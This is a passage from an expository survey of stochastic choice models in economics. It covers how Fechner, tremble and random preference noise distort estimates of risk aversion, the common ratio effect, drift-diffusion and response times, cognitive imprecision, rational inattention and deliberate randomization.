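The Fechner model also goes wrong when researchers use it to compare people. Suppose Leo has an *r* of 2, which makes him far more cautious than Maya. He would swap the coin flip for a sure $6.40, whereas she would want $9. He should therefore take a sure $10 over the coin flip even more reliably than she does. But with the same scale of 5, the Fechner model predicts that he takes the $10 only 57% of the time, compared with 84% for Maya. For someone with an *r* of 3, it predicts 51%, barely more than chance.

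This happens because utility has no natural unit. At *r* = 2, the formula puts the utilities of $4 and $16 only 0.19 units apart, whereas Maya's are 4 units apart. Leo's preference for the $10 is strong relative to his range but tiny in absolute terms, so the same amount of noise overwhelms it.

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, traces the problem to a gap in John Pratt's 1964 theory of risk aversion. The theory guarantees that if a less cautious person is indifferent between a safer and a riskier gamble, a more cautious person will not prefer the riskier one. It does not guarantee that the utility difference between the gambles keeps growing with *r*, which a Fechner model with equal noise would require. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that, with the standard utility functions, this difference never rises steadily with *r* when one gamble is a riskier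 version of the other.

One reply is that Leo may be less noisy. Researchers often estimate each person's noise along with *r*, and a large enough scale for Leo would put him back above Maya. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that this only moves the problem to other gambles. In the paper's example, Anne has an *r* of 0.8 and Bob has 0.3. Both make normally distributed errors, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob, so Anne is both more cautious and more precise. Offered a sure $10 or a coin flip for $4 or $16, Anne takes the $10 with probability 0.65 and Bob with probability 0.62, as expected.

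Tripling every payoff makes the choice one between $30 and a coin flip for $12 or $48. With these utility functions, multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change a person's preference between two gambles. But the probability of choosing the safe option becomes 0.69 for Anne and 0.74 for Bob. The same reversal occurs in the two other pairs that Sung and Wincelberg work through.

Multiplying the stakes by *k* multiplies a utility difference by *k*^(1 − *r*). Tripling them multiplies Anne's difference by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16. The ratio of Bob's difference to Anne's grows by a factor of √*k*, which eventually outweighs any fixed gap in noise. In this pair the order flips once the stakes rise by about 65%. An analyst who fitted the model only to the choices at triple stakes would conclude that Anne was more cautious, although she had taken more risks. Actual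 behaviour seems to differ. In an experiment David Bruner published in 2017, the more risk-averse participants chose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff less often.

Sung and Wincelberg also work out exactly which utility functions cause the problem. The second derivative u″ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the prize grows. If the ratio of the less risk-averse person's u″ to the more risk-averse person's, taken at the same amount *x*, has no upper limit, some pair of gambles will produce a reversal however noisy each person is. This holds even if the noise varies from pair to pair, as long as similar pairs have similar noise. For Bob and the more risk-averse Anne, the ratio is 0.375√*x*, which grows without limit.

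If the ratio has an upper limit, some noise levels produce no reversals. There is then a number *k* for which *k* × u(Anne) − u(Bob) is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The expected value of a concave function is at least as high for the safer of two gambles with the same average. So *k* times Anne's utility difference is never smaller than Bob's, and if her noise is 1/*k* times his, she takes the safer gamble at least as often as he does in every such pair.

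The tremble model avoids the problem because the chance of an error doesn't depend on the size of the utility difference. Anne chooses the safer gamble more often in every such pair as long as her tremble rate is lower than Bob's.

### Repairing the Fechner model

Wilcox's remedy, called contextual utility, divides the utility difference by the range of utilities at stake in the pair:

*P*(A) = *F*((U(A) − U(B)) / (u(best prize) − u(worst prize))).

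For the sure $10 and the coin flip, the ratio inside the brackets is 0.08 for Maya and 0.30 for Leo, so Leo now makes the cautious choice more reliably. Tripling the stakes doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same number. In Orme and Hey's data, models with contextual utility explained choices better than the ordinary Fechner and random preference models, and their advantage was larger in prediction. Under contextual utility, a more cautious person always takes the safer option more often when there are three possible prizes, but Apesteguia and Ballester found that this can fail when there are more than three.

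Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random preferences, which they call the random parameter model. If Leo draws his *r* from a distribution that lies above Maya's, he is always more likely to draw a value that favours the safer gamble. This guarantee does not extend to three or more options. Sung and Wincelberg give a case in which the more cautious person's choices, taken together, expose that person to more risk. The model also implies that a person whose *r* is always above zero will never choose a coin flip over its average payoff. Cautious people sometimes do, so researchers have to add a tremble to explain those choices.

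They propose keeping the Fechner noise and replacing the utility function. One candidate is ln(*x* + *c*), where a smaller *c* means more risk aversion. The ratio of second derivatives is then ((*x* + *c*(Anne))/(*x* + *c*(Bob)))², which never exceeds 1 because Anne has the smaller *c*. Another is a weighted average of two utility functions, one more risk-averse than the other. The researcher chooses the two functions in advance and estimates only the weight. With either candidate, a very cautious but very noisy person can still take risks that a steadier person refuses, which seems right. But the estimates can't be compared directly with the many published values of *r*.

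Contextual utility is the easiest of these changes to make in existing software and has the best record on real data so far. Sung and Wincelberg argue mathematically and do not test whether their utility functions predict choices better. But an ordinary Fechner model with the standard *r* is a poor choice for ranking people by caution at different stakes, and much published work relies on it.

### What noise does to inferred tastes

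A wrong noise model can give misleading results even for one person at one level of stakes. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) model a person whose tastes vary from choice to choice and who also makes Fechner errors. The person's utility function is *x*^α, where an exponent α below 1 means risk aversion. The exponent is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4, so it averages 0.9. The person chooses between $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. They prefer the $5 at the average exponent and on 60% of occasions, but with the errors they take the gamble 53% of the time.

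The reason is that utilities don't change in proportion to tastes. At an exponent of 0.4, the utility of the $5 is 0.65 units higher than that of the gamble, so with a logit scale of 1 the person takes the gamble 34% of the time. At 1.4, the gamble's utility is 3.04 units higher, and the person takes it 95% of the time. Errors therefore overturn the weak preferences of cautious moods more often than the strong preferences of adventurous ones. If the person's exponent were always 0.9, they would take the gamble 43% of the time.

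Differences in how much people's tastes vary can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a man takes the fair gamble 53% of the time and a woman 47%. If his tastes vary and hers don't, these figures imply an average exponent of about 0.9 for him and 0.95 for her, which makes him slightly more cautious even though he gambles more often. Bhatia and Loomes list published differences between men and women, Chinese and Americans, and people with and without time pressure that rest on comparisons of this kind. They say differences in noise could account for part of these findings, but don't claim that the findings are wrong.

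Fitting a full model doesn't solve the problem if the model leaves out one source of noise. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both sources and then fitted a model with Fechner errors only. Very cautious people came out as less cautious than they were, while risk-neutral people and some who liked risk came out as cautious. When the fitted model included both sources, it recovered the true exponents closely. But researchers don't know the true sources of noise in real data, and Bhatia and Loomes say that data alone can't yet identify them.

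### The common ratio effect

Noise may also explain part of the best-known evidence against expected utility theory. Suppose people choose between $8 for certain and an 80% chance of $10, and then between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four. Expected utility theory implies that a person who prefers the $8 in the first pair also prefers it in the second, yet the riskier option is usually much more popular in the second pair. This is the common ratio effect, a form of the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people took the sure payment, but 65% took the riskier option when both chances were divided by four.

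Dividing both chances by four also divides the utility difference by four, and in a Fechner model a smaller difference gives a choice probability closer to one half. With her *r* of 0.5 and scale of 5, Maya takes the sure $8 95% of the time but chooses the 25% chance of $8 only 68% of the time. She shows the common ratio effect although her underlying preferences follow expected utility theory exactly. The tremble and random preference models don't produce this effect. Maya's tremble rate is the same in both pairs, and under random preferences any *r* that favours the $8 in one pair favours it in the other, so in each model she is equally likely to choose the $8 option in both pairs.

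*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore distinguishes two tests. The weak test rejects expected utility if the share choosing the safer option differs between the pairs, which Fechner noise alone can cause, as with Maya. The strong test rejects it only if the majority switches between the safer and riskier options. Fechner noise can't cause that, because dividing a utility difference by four never changes its sign. Of 143 experimental designs that Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues collected in 2023, 79% show the common ratio effect on the weak test and 41% on the strong test. In another 7%, the majority switches from the riskier option to the safer one.

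The 41% is still a large share, but a switch in the majority doesn't always mean that someone violated expected utility theory. Suppose two thirds of a population prefer the safer option in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier one. If the cautious majority choose reliably in the first pair but at random in the second, and everyone else chooses reliably in both, the safer option's share falls from 67% to 33%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a theory with this much freedom in its noise is almost impossible to reject. They simulated 10,000 sets of choices by people who distort probabilities. The strong test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727 of them, while a test that allows any noise of this kind rejected it in three.

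Noise in how people perceive probabilities is a more serious problem for the strong test. In one example from Bhatia and Loomes, a person values money at face value, but their perception of probabilities depends on an exponent γ that varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and gives correct judgements at its average of 1. An 80% chance feels like 62% at the lower end and 90% at the upper end. The downward error is 18 percentage points and the upward one only 10, so on average the gamble looks worse than the sure $8. For small chances, the upward errors are larger. With Fechner errors added, the person usually takes the $8 in the first pair and the riskier gamble in the second, which is the full common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test is reliable when errors in perceived probabilities are symmetric, but the errors in this example are asymmetric.

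### Choices against stated valuations

Another way to separate noise from preference is to ask people for a value. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a test of the common ratio effect. Each person names the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $10, and then the prize for which a 25% chance of winning is as good as a 20% chance of $10. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts are equal apart from noise. The researchers found no systematic common ratio effect in these valuations.

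Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that averages of such valuations can mislead in either direction. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the amount and a gamble is truly worth $9 to them, which is a utility of 3. If errors are equally likely to raise or lower that utility by 1, the person names $16 or $4, which averages $10. If the chances of winning are halved, the same error shifts the utility by 2, so the person names $25 or $1, which averages $13. The average rises by $3 although the person's preferences follow expected utility theory. Smaller errors in the scaled-down question could instead hide a real effect. Counting how many people name a higher amount in the second question avoids this bias, but is reliable only if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

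In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and to price each one. One bet had a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Some researchers concluded from such preference reversals that people have no stable preferences and construct them according to how a question is asked.

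O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that people with stable preferences can give different results in choices and valuations if one method is noisier than the other. Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone who can have $10 instead. If the person's valuations have normal errors with a standard deviation of $1, they will name an amount below $10, which counts as preferring the safe option, about 2% of the time. If their errors in choices have a standard deviation of $4, they will choose the $10 about 31% of the time. This person looks more cautious in choices than in valuations, which is the usual finding, even though their preference is the same in both. With symmetric errors, stable preferences require only that each person's two probabilities of preferring the safe option lie on the same side of one half.

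O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of results a population with stable preferences could produce, and compared them with 323 earlier experiments and 424 from McGranaghan's group. In 70% to 80% of the experiments, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

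This test is weak because the results it permits cover at least half of all possible combinations. The newer experiments collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a sharper test of whether each person chooses the safe option as often as their own valuation implies. Assuming that tastes and errors are normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data.

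But the differences did not follow the traditional pattern. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. Neither was consistently more cautious when both options were two-outcome gambles. The test assumes both normally distributed errors and stable preferences, and a rejection could come from either assumption failing, so some of the rejections may reflect non-normal errors instead of unstable preferences.

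## Noise that arises while a person is deciding

The tremble, Fechner and random preference models describe the noise in people's choices but don't explain where it comes from. Other researchers derive choice probabilities from the process of deciding. In their models, people choose inconsistently because they gather evidence until it seems sufficient, because they perceive the payoffs imprecisely, or because attending closely takes more effort than it is worth.

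### Evidence that builds up

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the drift-diffusion model in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between two options keeps a running total, starting at zero, of how much the evidence favours one over the other. Each moment adds a small push towards the better option, called the drift, and a random push in either direction. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches an upper bound first, and the worse one if it reaches a lower bound first.

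Let *A* be the drift, *c* the size of the noise and *z* the distance from zero to each bound. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas equivalent to these:

*P*(better option) = 1/(1 + e^(−2*Az*/*c*²))

mean decision time = (*z*/*A*) × (2*P* − 1)

The first formula follows from the odds that the evidence points to the better option. If the two options are equally likely to be the better one, these odds are e^(2*Ax*/*c*²) to 1 when the total is a distance *x* from zero. The person always stops at a distance *z*, so the odds of a correct choice are e^(2*Az*/*c*²) to 1. The second formula follows from the average total when the person stops, which is (2*P* − 1)*z* because the total is *z* after a correct choice and −*z* after a wrong one. The total grows by *A* per second on average, so dividing its average by *A* gives the mean time.

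With a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and bounds at 1, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds on average. With bounds at 2, accuracy rises to 88%, but the mean time more than triples to 3.0 seconds. Which bounds produce more correct answers per minute depends on the gap between questions. If the next question comes one second after each answer, the lower bounds produce about 23 correct answers a minute and the higher bounds only 13. If the gap is 20 seconds, the higher bounds produce slightly more, 2.3 a minute against 2.1.

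If the drift is proportional to the difference in utility between the options, *A* = *k*(U₁ − U₂), the first formula is a two-option logit with a scale of 2*kz*/*c*². The scale therefore depends on how much evidence the person requires as well as how noisy that evidence is. A hurried shopper who halves the bounds also halves the scale, and so chooses less consistently even though their tastes haven't changed.

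### What response times add

A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The time taken is a clue to that strength, because a larger drift reaches the bound sooner. With bounds at 2, raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 cuts the mean time from 3.0 seconds to 1.0. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) notes that response times often fall as preferences get stronger, as the model predicts.

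Suppose Maya chooses both gamble A and gamble B over gamble C. If she chooses A quickly and B slowly, she probably prefers A to B, although she has never compared them. Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer published a method based on this idea in 2021, and *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) tested it. The method assumes that the utility difference a person perceives varies symmetrically around the true difference, and that larger perceived differences produce faster choices.

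The method requires the response time that corresponds to the true difference. Half of all perceived differences are larger than the true one, and these always lead to the preferred option. If Maya chooses A over C 80% of the time, the choices that result from these larger differences are the fastest 50/80, or 62.5%, of her choices of A, so the 62.5th percentile of her response times for A corresponds to the true difference. Comparing this response time with the equivalent one for B shows whether she prefers A or B, without any assumption about the shape of her utility function.

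Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied the method to two existing experiments in which people repeatedly chose between lotteries. They used only the choices that involved one reference lottery to predict the choices among the others. The method predicted 76% of choices correctly in the experiment with 60 people, and 72% in the one with 30. Four standard models, which estimated each person's risk aversion from the same choices but ignored how long the choices took, predicted at most 60% and 59% correctly, respectively.

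The advantage of 13 to 16 points may not be due to the times alone, because the standard models also had to summarise each person's tastes in one number. The advantage disappeared when the method had to predict how often people would choose each lottery, which requires the stronger assumption of Fechner errors. Its predictions were then off by an average of 21 percentage points in the first experiment and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model, which was a different model in each experiment.

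Tests of the full drift-diffusion model also favour using response times. In two experiments, Clithero (2018), *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, found that the model predicted new choices better than a logit. According to Clithero's conference abstract *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, the gain was small when the two items had very similar or very different values, and substantial in between. This makes sense because any model predicts roughly even odds when values are very close and near-certainty when they are far apart. The consumer experiments in *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* also favoured the drift-diffusion model over the logit, by a larger margin when predicting the choices of new consumers than when predicting further choices by the same consumers.

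### Why slow choices are less accurate

The main objection to the simple model comes from the same response times. In the model, the odds of being right at the bound are always e^(2*Az*/*c*²) to 1, so quick and slow answers to the same question should be equally accurate. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, cite many experiments in which slower answers are less accurate. A mixture of easy and hard questions would produce this pattern even in the simple model, because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also appears when people face the same problem repeatedly.

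The most general version of Ratcliff's 1978 model lets the drift vary from one occasion to the next. Errors are then slower on average than correct choices, because most of them occur when the drift is weak. This version fits the data better, but Fudenberg and colleagues object that the extra freedom has no natural interpretation. In their own model, the person doesn't know how far apart the two options are, and every second of thought reduces the person's utility. If the accumulated evidence is still near zero after a long time, the person infers that the options are about equally good and that more thought isn't worthwhile. The bounds therefore shrink towards zero, and late choices are based on weaker evidence.

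Shrinking bounds of this kind described more of the participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' data than constant bounds did. But they also prove that the model rules out almost nothing if the cost of thinking can change over time in any way, so it is testable only because they assume a constant cost.

### Imprecise numbers

The drift-diffusion model doesn't explain why the evidence is noisy. One possible reason is that people's sense of the numbers is imprecise. Khaw, Li and Woodford use this idea to explain why many people turn down small bets that would make them money on average. Economists usually attribute these refusals to the falling value of extra wealth, but in 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences. It implies that someone who would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, whatever their wealth, would also refuse one to lose $1,000 or win any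 sum.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, start from the way people judge the number of dots in a cloud without counting. Accuracy depends on the ratio of two numbers, so telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 50 from 60. A simple model reproduces this. The mind represents a number *n* by a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean log *n* and a fixed standard deviation ν, which gives

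*P*(person says cloud 2 has more dots) = Φ(log(*n*₂/*n*₁)/(√2 × ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ν = 0.2, the person gets both of these comparisons right 74% of the time.

One proposal is that people perceive sums of money with random error on a logarithmic scale and make the best decision they can with these noisy values. Someone who knows that their impressions are noisy should adjust each one towards the amounts they usually encounter. If the logarithms of those amounts have a standard deviation of σ and the noise has a standard deviation of ν, the best estimate of an amount's logarithm gives the impression a weight of β = σ²/(σ² + ν²). When σ = 1 and ν = 0.5, β is 0.8, so a prize that is twice a sure payment typically seems only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as large.

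This person now chooses between a certain $10 and a coin flip for $20. They want only to win as much as possible on average, and both options average $10. But $20 typically seems only 1.74 times as large as $10, so the sure $10 usually looks better than a half chance of $20, and they choose the gamble only 40% of the time. They become indifferent when the prize reaches about $24. If ν falls to 0.25, they take the $20 gamble 45% of the time and become indifferent at about $21. The same noise therefore makes their choices inconsistent and makes them look risk-averse. It also makes them look risk-seeking about losses, because a 50% chance of losing $20 seems milder than a sure loss of $10.

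Khaw and colleagues had 20 people choose between a sure payment of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of a larger one, repeating each pair several times in random order. As their model predicts, the share choosing the gamble depended mainly on the ratio of the two amounts, and people whose choices were more random were also more risk-averse. Khaw and colleagues cite a replication by Garcia and colleagues, which also found that people with a less precise sense of number chose more randomly and were more risk-averse. In other experiments they cite, extra mental work made people more cautious, and a narrower range of payoffs made choices less random.

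Bhatia and Loomes's simulations showed that a model with the wrong kind of noise can distort estimates of risk aversion, so the correlation between noise and caution is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments that change the mental load or the range of payoffs are more convincing, because fixed tastes don't explain why either change would matter.

Researchers usually can't tell whether an ordinary choice is a mistake or reflects an unusual taste. Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, avoided this problem by paying people according to the length of the line they chose from a set, so the longest line was always the right answer. Mistakes became more common as the choices got harder, and wrong choices took longer than right ones, as Fudenberg and colleagues' model predicts. The logit model, which assumes extreme-value errors, fitted the mistakes better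 than a model with normal errors. These results support the general idea that imprecise perception makes choices noisy, but an experiment with lines can't show whether it also causes risk aversion.

One objection is that people can read "$20" accurately. Khaw and colleagues reply that the noise arises later, when people recall and combine the amounts. Their formula assumes that noise affects each amount separately, but an experiment by Woodford, one of those colleagues, shows that it does not. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and asked which sequence had the higher average. They kept the numbers in each sequence the same and changed only the pairing. For example, 20, 50 and 80 might appear beside 22, 49 and 83, or beside 49, 83 and 22.

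People were more accurate when the paired numbers were close in value. They seem to compare the numbers pair by pair and accumulate the differences, which is closer to the drift-diffusion model. If they had formed a noisy impression of each number and then added up each sequence, the pairing would not have affected accuracy. For some participants, larger differences produced more noise, while for others they carried disproportionate weight in the total.

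The claim that imprecision alone explains risk attitudes also looks too strong. *Noise and Bias* reports that two experiments, on probability judgements and on people's attraction to guaranteed prizes, required a model with both imprecise valuation and simple rules of thumb.

### The energy cost of precision

Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that evolution has not reduced the imprecision that causes so many mistakes because precision takes energy. Making a small mistake, such as picking the second-best snack, is sometimes better than using the energy needed to avoid it. The brain uses about 400 of the roughly 2,000 kilocalories a person eats each day. If ten times the precision took ten times the energy, the brain would need another 3,600 kilocalories, and the person would have to eat almost three times as much.

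A brain with limited precision does best to spend it on the values it meets most often. Glimcher proposes that it does so by a process called divisive normalisation, which researchers first studied in vision. The signal for option 1 is

*V*₁^α / (*M* + the weighted sum of *V*^α over all the options on offer),

where *M* reflects the typical value and α sets the curve's shape. With α and the weights at 1 and *M* at 10, two options worth 12 and 10 produce signals of 0.375 and 0.313. Adding a third option worth 20 shrinks these to 0.231 and 0.192. The gap falls from 0.063 to 0.038, so if the noise in the signals stays the same size, the person will confuse the first two options more often. This breaks Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on a third.

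In an experiment Glimcher describes, hungry people stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. Each person then spent 300 trials bidding on only their ten favourites or only their ten least favourites. When they bid on all 30 snacks again, those who had seen only favourites bid less than before, and those who had seen only the least liked bid more. The effect wore off after about 45 trials. A fixed utility with random error added can't explain such a predictable shift.

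The experiment shows that people's valuations adapt, but it doesn't show that evolution has found the best balance between precision and energy. The tenfold calculation is an illustration, and Glimcher says it isn't yet clear how efficiently the nervous system represents value.

Brain scans can't yet settle the matter. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed an experiment in which people viewed 20 consumer goods while in a brain scanner and later chose between every pair twice, reversing 9.3% of their choices. People chose the good that had produced more brain activity 56% of the time overall, and 83% of the time when the two goods were furthest apart in the ranking. Measurement error was large, and the scans predicted choices barely as well as price and quality ratings did.

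### Costly attention

Glimcher's trade-off operates over evolutionary time, but a person might also make a trade-off for each decision, thinking hard about a house and hardly at all about a sandwich. Economists call this rational inattention. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that it leads to a version of the logit.

In their model, a person starts with beliefs about how good the options might be and can learn anything about them at a price of λ per unit of information. Someone who chooses in the same way whatever the facts are needs no information. The more the choice probabilities in a particular situation differ from the person's average ones, the more the person has to learn. If *P*ᵢ is the probability of choosing option *i* in that situation and *P*ᵢ⁰ is its average over all the situations the person thinks possible, the cost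 is λ times the sum of *P*ᵢ × ln(*P*ᵢ/*P*ᵢ⁰). The probabilities that give the highest expected utility after subtracting this cost are

*P*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ⁰ e^(*v*ᵢ/λ) / (the sum of *P*ⱼ⁰ e^(*v*ⱼ/λ) over all the options),

where *v*ᵢ is the option's true utility. If all the options look equally promising beforehand, the *P*⁰ terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the plain logit with a scale of 1/λ. Otherwise prior expectations tilt the choice. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 20% of mornings and drives on the rest, and λ is 1. On a morning when the bus is better by one unit of utility, she takes it with probability 40%, whereas the plain logit gives 73%. An option that looks poor enough beforehand has a *P*⁰ of zero, so she never chooses it, even when it happens to be the best.

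The formula also handles the red and blue buses. A commuter who knows that they are identical learns about both by learning about one, so the two buses share the *P*⁰ that the single bus had. If the car and the bus looked equally good beforehand, she takes a bus on 73% of the mornings when the bus is better than the car by one unit, whether there is one bus or two. Under the plain logit, adding the second bus would raise this to 84%.

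When attention takes effort, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which no random utility model with fixed utilities allows. Suppose the bus beats the train only on rainy days, and rain is so rare that a commuter takes the train without checking the forecast. Then the city opens a cycle path that is very pleasant in dry weather but dangerous in rain. She now checks the forecast every morning and takes the bus when it will rain. The theory specifies what people will learn when facing each set of options, which a defence of stable preferences against the decoy effect must do.

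The strongest objection is that the cost of information ignores how similar things look. Suppose a person earns $1 for correctly saying which of two clouds has more dots. The utilities are the same whether the clouds have 50 and 51 dots or 50 and 100, so the logit formula gives the same accuracy for both pairs. People are far more accurate with the second pair. Economists can replace the cost formula with one that makes similar clouds harder to tell apart, but the choice probabilities then no longer follow this logit.

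### Experiments that would separate the three

The accounts overlap. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, for example, a person accumulates evidence and weighs the value of further attention against the time it takes. But the simple versions of these accounts make different predictions that researchers can test.

One test multiplies every payoff by the same number. Costly attention predicts more accurate choices, because the utilities grow while λ stays the same. Imprecise perception predicts no change, because the ratios between payoffs stay the same, and the choices in Khaw, Li and Woodford's experiment fit that prediction better. But *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by the same researchers, found that when people stated a price, the stakes changed the size of the risk premium and even its sign. The paper also explains this with cognitive noise, so that explanation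 can't depend only on payoff ratios.

Interrupting people is a better test of accumulation. If an experimenter demands an answer after *T* seconds, the person picks whichever option is ahead, and Bogacz and colleagues give the probability of a correct answer as Φ(*A*√*T*/*c*). With drift *A* = 0.5 and noise *c* = 1, this is 69% after one second and 84% after four. If people instead relied on a single noisy impression of the numbers, they would be no more accurate after four seconds than after one.

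An experimenter could test costly attention by making one option the better one on more trials. People should then choose it more often even on trials where it is worse, because its *P*⁰ has risen. A drift-diffusion model can produce the same effect if the total starts closer to that option's bound, but choices of that option should then also become faster. Recording response times would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

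## Choosing at random on purpose

Some economists argue that people often change their answers on purpose, whereas models based on noise, imprecise perception or limited attention treat these changes as unintended. In their view, someone who picks gamble A one time and gamble B the next wants a mixture of the two, and gets it by answering both ways.

Most experiments let participants randomize on purpose, because the researcher pays out on only one answer, drawn at random at the end. A participant who sees the same pair of gambles four times and picks each gamble twice has an even chance of playing either one if the draw falls on that pair, just as if they had tossed a coin.

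### When a coin toss beats both options

Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two gambles is worth the average of the two, so it can never be worth more than the better gamble. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, pointed out that people who don't follow this theory may prefer the toss to either gamble, even if their preferences are fixed.

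Suppose Nadia scores every gamble by multiplying its average payoff by the average square root of its payoffs. Big prizes mainly raise the first number and reliable ones the second, so a gamble needs some of both to score well. She can have $4 for certain or a one-in-eight chance of $64.

| Option | Average payoff | Average square root | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 for certain | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One-in-eight chance of $64 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
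| Coin toss between the two | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |

If Nadia takes the long shot with probability *a*, her score is (4 + 4*a*)(2 − *a*). This is highest at *a* = 0.5, so she does best by flipping a fair coin. A researcher who asks her many times will see her choose each option about half the time, even though her preferences never change and she makes no mistakes.

In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2012, final version 2019), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues built a general theory on this idea. They assume that people consider every mixture of the available options and pick the one whose final chances of each prize they like best. In this model, people don't enjoy randomising for its own sake.

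Choice probabilities fit this theory if and only if they pass a consistency condition. Suppose that Nadia could have mixed the options on menu 1 to get the same chances of each prize as her choices from menu 2 give her. What she chose from menu 1 must then be at least as good for her as anything on menu 2, so no option on menu 2 may dominate it. The condition extends this reasoning to chains of menus of any length.

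In one version of the theory, a person has several utility functions, works out what a gamble is worth under each, and judges it by the lowest value. Mixing then hedges against the person's doubts about their own tastes. If the number of utility functions is finite, such people want to mix if and only if they also show the attraction to certainty that underlies the common ratio effect.

### How an added option can raise another's share

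In random utility models, adding an option can't raise another option's share. Nadia breaks this rule. Suppose she is also offered a ticket with a 50% chance of $3.90 and a one-in-sixteen chance of $64, which is slightly worse than her coin toss between the other two options. When all three options are available, she ignores the ticket and picks the long shot half the time. Without the sure $4, the ticket is nearly the best thing she can get, and her best mixture is about 93% ticket and 7% long shot. Adding the sure $4 therefore raises the long shot's share from about 7% to 50%.

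Offering the sure $4 alongside the ticket and the long shot therefore raises the long shot's share from 7% to 50%. The sure $4 and the long shot are complements, because the long shot appeals to Nadia mainly when she can combine it with something safe. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who strictly prefers some mixture to its parts must break the rule somewhere. The only person whose behaviour fits both their theory and a random utility model is one who has a single fixed utility function and varies their choices only when indifferent.

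The theory doesn't explain the best-known violations, though. A decoy that is worse than another option in every respect is never part of the best mixture, so adding one shouldn't change a person's choices unless they are indifferent.

People could also randomise on purpose without breaking the rule that an added option never raises another's share. In one such model, which Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki published in 2015, a person chooses the probabilities *p*(*z*) that maximise the sum of u(*z*)*p*(*z*) − *c*(*p*(*z*)) over the options *z*. The function *c* is convex and can reward spreading choices out. If *c*(*p*) = *p* ln *p*, the best probabilities are exactly those of the logit, so a good fit for the logit doesn't show that a person's choices vary by accident.

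### Different answers to the same question in a row

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported the best-known test in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked 80 participants to choose between the gambles in each of ten pairs. Each pair came up three times, with other questions in between, and a fourth time with the option of paying a small fee to let a coin toss decide. Later, they showed participants seven of the pairs three times in a row and told them beforehand about the repetition.

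When the repeats were far apart, 90% of participants changed at least one answer, but in more than 78% of cases the answer was the same all three times. When the repeats came in a row, 71% of participants still changed at least one answer, although they could hardly have forgotten what they had just chosen. About 29% paid for a coin toss at least once.

Nearly all the variation came from pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had classified as hard, meaning neither gamble was obviously better. In one hard pair, participants chose between an equal chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a gamble paying between 32 and 56. In an easy pair, they chose between a sure 85 tokens and an equal chance of 12, 14, 16 or 96. In a survey afterwards, most participants said they had varied their answers deliberately. Participants also took longer over the first of three consecutive repeats than over the next two. Agranov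 and Ortoleva interpreted this as a sign that people decided at the start how to mix their answers and then carried out the plan.

Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Applicants to German medical schools had to submit several rankings of universities at once, and 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other.

### Switching and strength of preference

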